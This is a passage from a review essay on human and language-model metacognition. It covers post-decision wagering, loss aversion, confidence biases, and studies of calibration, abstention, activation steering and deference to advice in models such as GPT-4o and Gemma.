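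The evidence that blindsight patients lack visual experience is their own report, and people may interpret "seeing" differently or hesitate to report a vague impression. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) therefore had people bet a small or a large sum after each answer, which they won if the answer was right and lost if it was wrong. *Betting on Consciousness*, by Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff, reports that a blindsight patient, GY, correctly said whether a faint pattern was present on 70% of trials but placed the large bet after only 48% of his correct answers. He placed the large bet when he consciously saw the stimulus.

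The researchers found a similar gap in healthy people who had studied strings of letters that followed a hidden rule. The participants classified new strings with 81% accuracy but bet high after only 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their errors. That corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.57, so the bets carried only a little information about accuracy.

Bets also depend on how much people dislike losing. Suppose a person has confidence p in an answer and feels a loss L times as strongly as a gain of the same size. The larger bet adds as much to the possible gain as to the possible loss, so it is worth placing only if p is greater than L(1 − p), which means

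$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A person who weighs losses and gains equally should bet high whenever his answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated that 13 people weighed losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains on average. If we ignore the other ways their model adjusts the value of money, this raises the threshold to 73%. Someone who knew that 70% of his answers were right, but not which ones, would then never bet high, so he would seem unaware of his accuracy even though he had judged it correctly.

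In their experiment, people decided whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum, which ranged from £1 to £10, on their answer. As the larger sum grew, they chose it less often, although they classified the strings just as well. For the hardest strings, the bets also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right, with type 2 d' falling from 0.91 in the £1 condition to 0.50 in the £10 condition.

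In *Post-decision wagering* (2009), Persaud, who invented the method, reviews such objections. Clifford and colleagues had shown that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's behaviour using the same evidence for his answers and his bets. Persaud replies that GY must have used that evidence differently for answering and for betting, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. This reply is unconvincing, because anyone who wants to avoid losses will set a stricter criterion for betting than for answering.

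Risk aversion doesn't fully explain why people can perform better than chance when their bets show little confidence. Dienes and Seth had people classify letter strings, then stake a reward on either their answer or a random draw, with nothing to lose. Attitudes to risk no longer affected the choice, but people still classified the strings better than chance when they chose the random draw. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* likewise found that risk aversion accounts for some, but not all, of the gap between performance and bets in a card game.

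Higher-order theories of consciousness hold that a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as having that perception. Supporters cite blindsight as a case of visual processing without this further representation, and prefrontal damage and stimulation as evidence of where the brain might produce it. However, inferring experience from confidence is contentious. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* disputes that bets measure awareness directly. In *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition* (Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues, 2022), 26 researchers agreed on shared aims and included the relationship between metacognition and consciousness among the questions they expected to stay open for at least ten years.

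### Surer but no more accurate

Experimenters can also make healthy people more confident without making them more accurate. One method is to raise the contrast of a picture while adding enough visual noise that the picture is no easier to identify. Another is to superimpose two digits, ask which has the higher contrast, and raise the contrast of both. Rollwage and colleagues used a version of this approach with moving dots to raise confidence in their study of confirmation bias.

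The usual explanation is that people choose by comparing the evidence for both options but then base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the option they chose. This positive evidence bias can even make confidence a worse guide to accuracy as accuracy improves. Suppose an experimenter keeps the contrast of stimulus S1 fixed and raises the contrast of S2. People then confuse the two less often. But to mistake a strong S2 for S1, they must by chance have even stronger evidence for S1, and if they count only that evidence, they will be very confident in the error. Among S1 answers, meta-d' therefore falls as d' rises, and experiments have found this pattern in people.

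Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why the brain would ignore relevant evidence. In *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, they proposed a circuit in which neurons that strongly inhibit one another drive choices, while less inhibited neurons drive confidence. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* points out that such models build this bias in from the start.

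In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb and colleagues (2023) trained artificial neural networks to classify images and to predict the probability that each classification was correct. Nothing in the training rewarded a bias, but the networks developed one. When accuracy was matched, their confidence was about five percentage points higher for images with high contrast and high noise than for images with low contrast and low noise.

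The bias comes from the training images. For the handwritten digits, contrast varied tenfold and noise only twofold, so contrast was the better clue to whether an answer would be right. Webb and colleagues tested this explanation by changing those images. When only contrast varied, the bias grew to 27 points. When only noise varied, it reversed, and when the ratio of contrast to noise stayed fixed, it disappeared. A network's confidence was also most informative under the conditions it had trained on. The bias is therefore a good strategy for the training images and looks like an error only when an experimenter breaks the usual link between contrast and accuracy. People may have learned their bias in the same way, from a world in which signal strength varies a lot.

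*Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) offers another rational explanation, that people consider more possibilities than the experimenter has in mind. Suppose that the log-evidence is 2 for the chosen option and 1 for its rival. If these are the only options, confidence is 0.73 and doesn't change when both values rise by 1. If there are eight other possibilities with log-evidence of 0, the same rise increases confidence from 0.41 to 0.57, because the two leading options are now further ahead of the rest. An ideal observer who considers these other possibilities would therefore be more confident when the evidence for both leading options is stronger.

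These explanations don't cover all the data. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* found that rational models could reproduce the bias when people told two stimuli apart, but not the opposite bias when people judged whether a stimulus was present. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people take the reliability of their evidence into account, but that simple rules of thumb describe their confidence ratings better than Bayes' rule. The bias itself is also in some doubt. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* notes that models built on it usually rank poorly against models with a noisy confidence readout.

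### How one readout can look like two modules

Performance, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity can each change while the other two stay the same. The prefrontal patients lost metacognitive sensitivity while their accuracy and average confidence stayed normal, much like the rats whose orbitofrontal cortex Lak and colleagues silenced. Anything that lowers every confidence rating by the same amount changes only calibration. Performance alone would change if System A from the first section moved to harder questions and reported 60% confidence on all of them. Its accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%, but it would still be perfectly calibrated and its AUROC would still be 0.5. An improvement in one is therefore no evidence of an improvement in the others. A language model's stated confidence may also track something other than correctness, such as its commitment to an answer.

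It doesn't follow that the brain has a separate module for confidence, because the single stream with a noisy readout described earlier can produce some of the same dissociations. Let x be the signal whose sign determines the choice, and let the confidence reading be

$$r = |x| - k + \varepsilon$$

where k is a constant loss of signal and ε is random noise with an average of zero. Neither affects the choice. Raising k lowers every reading equally and so changes calibration alone. Adding noise leaves the average reading alone but scrambles the order. For an observer who is right 84% of the time, noise as large as the noise in x lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67 and the M-ratio from 1 to a little over one half. That is close to the pattern in the prefrontal patients.

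Shekhar explains the stimulation results with a model of this kind. In simulations, weakening the signal sent to the confidence stage reproduced the effect of dorsolateral pulses, and reducing the noise at that stage reproduced the effect of anterior pulses. Even a double dissociation can come from two steps in the same chain of processing. It rules out a single shared resource, but it doesn't show that confidence relies on separate evidence from the decision.

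The networks trained by Webb and colleagues show the same pattern on a larger scale. Two dimensions captured over 97% of the variation in each network's last internal layer. One predicted the choice and the other predicted confidence, but the second was close to the absolute value of the first, like |x| in the formula. When the researchers imitated damage to the visual cortex by shrinking activity in the first layer to 1% of normal, the networks still classified images well, but meta-d' fell to about zero, as in severe blindsight. This may be because the choice depends on the signal's direction, which survived, while confidence depends on its size, which was now tiny on every trial.

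Damage to the networks' last internal layer did not selectively impair confidence, as prefrontal damage did in patients. Webb and colleagues suggest that this is partly because units for choice and confidence were mixed together in that layer, whereas the brain tends to group neurons with similar functions. Selective impairment after damage may therefore reveal more about where the brain computes choice and confidence than about whether the two use different evidence. In a language model, altering the activations at the post-answer token can't change an answer the model has already given, so it could affect stated confidence alone even if that confidence were a purely first-order readout.

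## Testing whether language models know when they are wrong

Developers of many widely used models keep the activations private, so outside researchers usually have to judge a model's self-knowledge from its behaviour. They can ask for a confidence rating and check how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, or they can let the model decline questions and check which ones it declines. Both methods come from research on people and animals, but they are harder to apply to language models, which often answer in free text and whose ratings are also generated text.

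### Scoring the ratings

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 on three two-option tasks. The full results, with AUROCs in brackets, show how much the findings depend on the measure.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
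| Deleted "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

GPT-5 used its evidence about equally well in all three tasks, as measured by M-ratio, although its AUROC varied a good deal. The M-ratio of Mistral's model varied between tasks, so a good M-ratio on one task does not guarantee a good one on another.

The bottom right cell combines a respectable M-ratio of 0.69 with a nearly useless AUROC of 0.55. Its meta-d' is 0.86, and an ideal observer with a d' of 0.86 would reach an AUROC of about 0.64 if it could give finely graded ratings. But the models used the whole five-point scale only in the first task, and at worst Mistral's model used essentially two points. Many right and wrong answers therefore received the same rating, and the AUROC counts each such tie as half a correct ranking. This lowers the AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones,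 but meta-d' estimates the quality of the evidence behind the ratings.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied this clumping by changing the confidence scale. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

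With the 0–100 scale, the M-ratios ran from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. A 0–20 scale raised all of them, to between 0.68 and 0.95. A 60–100 scale lowered them to between 0.43 and 0.69, because the models still gave mostly numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's reports fell clearly outside it. Someone who was only converting a probability into new units would not make these mistakes. Stated confidence seems to depend partly on which numbers usually appear in such answers.

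The M-ratios themselves are hard to interpret, for a reason that Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains. Dai and Wang's questions have no S1 and S2 from which to calculate d', so they calculated it from the confidence reports as well. Suppose the internal confidence signal follows a bell curve centred on 0 for wrong answers and on δ for right ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. For any cut-off t,

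$$z(\text{share of right answers above } t) - z(\text{share of wrong answers above } t) = (\delta - t) - (-t) = \delta$$

If d' and meta-d' are both calculated with this formula, they both equal δ, so their ratio is 1 however good the confidence is. A different ratio means only that the curves have some other shape. Dai and Wang's M-ratios therefore cannot be compared with those of Servajean and Servajean.

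Dai and Wang's finding about scales holds in a weaker form. Meta-d' also rose on the 0–20 scale, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2, while accuracy stayed about the same. But they measured meta-d' with cut-offs at 90% and 95% of the scale. When reports cluster on a few numbers, a small change of scale can move a whole cluster across a cut-off. Computing an AUROC for each scale would avoid this problem.

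### Answers in free text

Signal detection theory is hard to apply to free text because it assumes a choice between two options, S1 and S2, and a model asked for the capital of Mongolia can give any answer. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) got round this by converting multiple-choice questions into two-option ones. The theory then applies, but the test no longer covers free-text answers.

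Cacioli tested whether language models' confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, as the theory assumes. Four small models from 2024 (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B) each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the answer's average log-probability per token. If both distributions are bell curves, plotting z for right answers against z for wrong answers as the confidence cut-off moves gives a straight line whose slope is the width of the wrong-answer curve divided by the width of the right-answer curve. The lines were almost perfectly straight, although seven points are a weak test of straightness. On one question set, TriviaQA, the slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, so equal widths were a poor assumption for most of the models.

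Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper and found that it ranked the models almost exactly as these slopes did (a rank correlation of 0.95). It was measuring the shape of the curves. The current version replaces it with a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when the confidence is unknown, and I is the average amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. System A from the first section would score 0 and System B would score 1. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, so H is 0.97 bits. If the more confident half of its answers are right 80% of the time and the other half 40%, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.85 bits and the score is only 0.13, even though the confidence is useful.

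On TriviaQA, the scores ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. All four models scored lower on science and technology than on any other topic, so an average over topics can hide a low score on one of them.

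Free-text answers also have to be graded, and grading errors can be mistaken for findings about a model's self-knowledge. Cacioli had earlier reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. But the automatic grader often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better grading, the accuracy of Mistral's model rose by 13 points, its confidence score fell from first to third among the four models, and the link between low accuracy and informative confidence disappeared on the second set of questions. About 18% of the answers the new grader rejects are correct, so the current ranking could also change.

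### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence and accuracy of eleven models from 2024 and 2025, five of which reason at length before answering. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 59%, but most were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from a college admission test.

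People show the same hard–easy effect, and it can arise without any bias. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two equally common kinds of question. It reports 70% confidence on both, but gets 90% of one kind right and 50% of the other. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. If a researcher sorts the questions by how often the model got them right, the model will look 20 points underconfident on the easy ones and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

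Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, a test whose difficulty is clear from the question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. For the 1-year margin, the models reported 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. For the 20-year margin, they reported 81% when it was 92%. Between these extremes, confidence rose by only 0.56 percentage points for each percentage point of true probability. A straight line through the two averages crosses perfect calibration at about 66%, with overconfidence below that and underconfidence above it.

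Nearly all of this came from the models that answer without long reasoning. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and larger, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

The hard–easy effect makes calibration harder to fix than it seemed in the first section. Subtracting nine points from every confidence report would correct the overall average, but it would worsen underconfidence on easy questions and leave much of the overconfidence on hard ones. A correction fitted to one set of questions works only for questions of similar difficulty. The law school result also needs some caution, because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every model had answered in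 a usable form.

### Games in which the model can pass

A model's confidence ratings depend on how it uses numbers or words to express probability. Christopher Ackerman avoided ratings in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026). He gave models a choice whose best option depends on what they know, as researchers did when they let monkeys decline a test. In the delegation game, a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate.

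A model can play this game fairly well without consulting its own knowledge. It might hand over every question about an obscure date, much as a rat could learn to give up on near-even odour mixtures. A partial correlation removes the contribution of such cues. Let x be handing a question over, y being unable to answer it, and z how hard the question looks from its wording:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

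If a model's confidence has a correlation of 0.4 with whether its answers are correct, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with some feature of the question's wording, then controlling for that feature reduces the correlation between confidence and correctness to 0.06. In that case, nearly all the model's apparent self-knowledge is a reaction to the wording.

Ackerman found that models relied heavily on surface cues of this kind. Some self-knowledge remained after he controlled for them, but the partial correlations reached at most about 0.3 to 0.5, leaving at least three quarters of the remaining variation unexplained. In another part of the study, as Liu and colleagues describe it, models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use that information. A test that does not control for surface cues will exaggerate models' self-knowledge.

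### A thousand questions, with and without a way out

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough study of declining to answer, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each four options: the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. The main experiments used 1,000 questions and had four phases.

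In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options for each question. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers recorded its log-probability confidence, then showed it each question again with its answer and asked it to state its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers had not yet mentioned declining to answer, so neither measure could reflect a decision to do so.

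The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve to predict declining from the first-phase confidence, C:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(C-0.77)/0.2}}$$

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at 77% confidence. The 0.2 measures how gradual the change from declining to answering was. The curve predicts that the model declines 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97% confidence.

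Confidence was a much better predictor of whether GPT-4o declined to answer than the alternatives Kumaran and colleagues tried. These were GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question over 20 runs with shuffled options, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and topic. In a statistical model that included all of these predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. Controlling for average accuracy, like replaying identical dots to a monkey, shows that the choice depends on GPT-4o's state on that trial. The control for surface cues is weaker, since the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in a simple representation of the questions. Ackerman's results suggest that the remaining variation could matter.

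The other models behaved similarly but differed widely in how readily they declined.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Declined | Right when it answered | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen, which do not match those shares. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions.

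Part of this caution comes from the prompt, which included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." The betting formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 77% for someone who minds an error about 3.3 times as much as they value a correct answer. The 77% threshold reflects the instructions as well as the model, so a different prompt would probably change it.

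Declining 57% of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would have answered the declined questions as it did in the first phase, it lost about 34 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 23 errors. Its log-probability confidence on these questions had an AUROC of 0.746, so it had the information to decline much more selectively. If that confidence follows equally wide bell curves for right and wrong answers, giving only its most confident 43% of answers would have raised its accuracy to about 82%.

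### Steering the decision to decline

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B as it answered 500 questions, to test whether its confidence causes it to answer or decline. To find a steering direction, they took trials on which Gemma had answered correctly and calculated the margin between its probability for the best answer and its probability for declining. They then averaged the activations over 25 trials with a large margin and subtracted the average over 25 trials with a small margin. Adding this direction to the activations at the last token of the prompt should make Gemma more willing to answer, and subtracting it should make Gemma less willing. They limited the change to at most 6% of the size of the activations.

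Without steering, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The effect was largest at layer 31, around the middle of the network. Since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, it was not just disrupting the model.

Did the push work by changing confidence or by changing how cautiously the model used it? Kumaran and colleagues addressed this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into routes. The first route runs through confidence, measured as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of declining. The second runs through policy, the curve that links a given confidence to a chance of declining. For each route, they multiplied the effect of steering on the intermediate quantity by the effect of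 that quantity on the log-odds of declining:

| Route | Steering changes it by | It changes the log-odds of declining by | Product | Compared with the total of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67% |
| Policy | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26% |

A direct effect of −0.32 remained, so the three parts add up to more than the total. This can happen with log-odds, and it means the percentages are not shares of a whole.

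The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers defined the confidence route. Gemma always printed the option with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than the best answer. The supposed intermediate step is the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so finding that it accounts for most of the effect is close to finding that the model prints its most probable option. Kumaran and colleagues recognise the problem in the fourth phase, where they treat confidence measured alongside the option to decline as a product of the decision. A more informative analysis would leave out declining and use the probability of the best answer relative to the other three.

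The steering direction has a similar problem. Gemma also gave more probability to declining on trials with a small margin (0.27 on average, against 0.12), so the direction may partly represent declining itself. The accuracy figures support this reading. When steering made Gemma decline two thirds of the questions, it got 59.2% of the rest right. When it answered 93% of the questions, it got 53.7% of those right. Steering changed how many questions Gemma answered far more than how well it chose them. The experiment shows that something inside the network controls declining and that researchers can change it, but it is less clear whether it represents the chance of being correct.

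### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The model had to estimate its confidence without writing it out, since it could print only a single number for its choice. The model declined to answer more often at higher thresholds. For GPT-4o, first-phase confidence and the threshold had about equally large effects on whether it declined.

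For each model, Kumaran and colleagues found the threshold at which a given confidence makes answering and declining equally likely. For GPT-4o it is roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T50 equal to C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's value is 46, so if the prompt asks for 60% confidence, GPT-4o will usually decline a question on which it is 80% confident. The corresponding values are about 54 for Gemma, 67 for Qwen and 76 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction on average, but its choices changed only gradually around that point. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold by ten points improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about one point.

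The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% and about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They disclosed this, and 13 of the 20 versions produced frequent declining at that threshold, but they still chose the prompt for the behaviour they wanted to study. The result is a reason to test whether an instruction to answer only when 90% sure has any effect on a model as worded.

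### One confidence signal or two?

In all four models, log-probability confidence and stated confidence each helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. Stated confidence did so even though it predicted correctness less well, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the log-probabilities are close to a first-order signal, and that stated confidence, which the model gives with its own answer in context, reflects a partly separate evaluation. They add that the results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish it.

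A single signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose one internal quantity determines whether the language model declines to answer, and each measure is that quantity plus its own noise. The two measures together would estimate the quantity better than either alone, so each would improve the prediction of whether the model declines, even after controlling for the other. The noisier measure would also predict correctness less well.

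A linear probe could predict much of both confidence measures from Gemma's activations just before its answer in the first phase. The activations also predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for both measures (AUROC 0.77). However, they only weakly separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.59), and the part of that information not already in the two measures did not help predict which questions Gemma would decline. Much of what makes Gemma decline is therefore neither measured confidence nor hidden knowledge of the right answer, which may be why the models gained so little accuracy from declining. In a later two-stage study, Kumaran looks more closely at what stated confidence tracks instead.

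Declining to answer is also a weaker test than detecting an error. In the second phase, the model hasn't yet given an answer that it could judge to be wrong, and a first-order system could decline whenever its best option is weak. The study shows that models use information about their own uncertainty, which all three formal accounts allow.

### Old models and newer ones

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all four models in the abstention study answered without step-by-step reasoning. Results from newer models are mixed. Michael and colleagues found reasoning models much better calibrated on LifeEval. According to Liu and colleagues, however, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning can make a model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right, even while raising its accuracy. The survey also describes work by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave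 to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, whereas GPT-4o could not. The newest models discussed here are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Dai and Wang tested, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The abstention rates and thresholds above are best treated as specific to the models and prompts tested, and a user would have to measure them again for a current system.

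## What language models do after they have answered

After a language model answers a question, it can keep its answer, revise it or defer to someone who disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied all three behaviors in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. The figures here come from the preprint.

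### Advice, with the first answer shown or hidden

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of a city. A second prompt then gave it advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser and made its answer agree with Gemma's, contradict it or stay concealed. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers measured its log-probability confidence in the first choice both times, even if its final answer was different.

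Gemma has only the text in its context, so deleting its answer removes any record of it. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just said.

Gemma changed its answer on 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and on 13.1% when it was visible. Gemma changed a visible answer only when the advice contradicted it, and did so on 39.2% of those trials, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points.

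The second-order account predicts that a model's confidence will rise when it sees its own answer, and the first-order account does not. But the rise is far larger than it would be for an ideal rater. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's second confidence matched its first almost exactly on average, so it seems to have lost little information that seeing the answer could restore. A rise from 0.75 to 0.96 would be justified if the answer came from an independent adviser with 89% accuracy, but Gemma's own answer was not independent. Gemma's behavior resembles that of Fleming and Daw's rater who overestimates the actor's ability.

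Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues checked three other explanations:

- **Copying.** Gemma might simply repeat the visible answer. The researchers had it pick the even number from a pair and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own. This rules out blind copying on a trivial task, though Gemma might still copy when it is unsure.
- **Text over memory.** Gemma might trust anything written in the prompt over what it has to recall. When the prompt also listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, which supplied everything needed to answer, the effect was about as large (17.2% against 33.2%).
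- **Any earlier answer.** Gemma might stick to whatever answer came first. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, the effect disappeared (33.2% with the answer shown, 31.3% with it hidden).

The last result is the opposite of what an ideal observer would do. Another model's answer is new evidence if that model does better than chance, whereas Gemma's own answer comes from knowledge it can still draw on.

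### How far should advice move a model?

Suppose a model has confidence C in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability r picks the other option. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{answer correct}) = \frac{C(1-r)}{C(1-r) + (1-C)\,r}$$

If confidence is 0.7 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, both terms in the denominator are 0.21 and the result is 0.5. The two opinions are equally reliable and cancel out, so confidence should fall by 0.2.

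When the models' own answers were hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, GPT-4o's by 2.44 times and Gemma 3 27B's by 3.40 times. In this example, those factors would lower confidence from 0.7 to 0.18, 0.21 and 0.02 respectively, although the averages cover many levels of confidence and accuracy. Supportive advice changed the same models' confidence by 1.08 to 1.26 times the ideal amount.

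The point at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers shows the same excess. An ideal observer switches when its own confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. This holds even if the observer and adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because when they disagree on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched below |
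|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma treated an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is chance on two-option questions, as if it were right 77% of the time.

People tend to make the opposite error. In experiments by Rollwage and colleagues, people who were confident in a choice gave little weight to dots that contradicted it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found no such confirmation bias in the models. They suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to defer, but note that ordinary deference should make models give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement, and the models did so only for disagreement.

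The contrast with people is probably real but smaller than the ratios suggest. Confidence of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall by 0.9. Suppose a model treats advisers who are 70% accurate as if they were 96% accurate, whichever side they favour. Supportive advice then raises its confidence from 0.9 to 0.995, when the ideal is 0.955, and opposing advice lowers it to 0.27, when the ideal is 0.79. The change is 1.8 times the ideal for supportive advice and 5.9 times for opposing advice, although the model gives both the same excess weight. Some true asymmetry seems to remain, because this explanation predicts a larger overshoot for supportive advice than the models showed. The studies also used different kinds of evidence, since Rollwage's participants saw more of the stimulus, whereas the models read someone else's opinion of it.

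When the model can see its answer, the two biases push its confidence in opposite directions. After opposing advice, average confidence was 9 points above the ideal in Gemma 3 12B, within a point of it in the 27B version, and 25 points below it in GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its answer 83.8% of the time when that answer was visible. A model whose confidence looks about right after criticism may therefore have two large biases that cancel out.

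### Identical answers from the model and from a user

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers showed six open models a multiple-choice question and an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn. On general-knowledge questions, the average gap was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models gave percentages and 27 when they used words such as "high". The study's headline figure of up to 26% comes from this last average. Gaps for individual models ranged from 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B, percentages)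 to 46 (Qwen3 30B, words). GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias, and their explanation follows second-order logic: if the model produced this answer, it must have had grounds for it. But in the main experiment, the model hadn't produced the answer. The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, so three out of four "own" answers were wrong. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer" in the percentage prompts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a label and a position in the conversation more than the effect of having chosen an answer.

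Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. This cut the expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the type of rating. The size of the benefit depends on the test's design. When a test rates all four options, well-calibrated confidence averages 25%, and these models averaged far more, so anything that lowers their confidence helps. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 80% would become less well calibrated if its confidence fell by 27 points. The remedy also reduced calibration error by 6 to 18 points on open-ended knowledge questions, which have no listed options, and this partly answers the objection.

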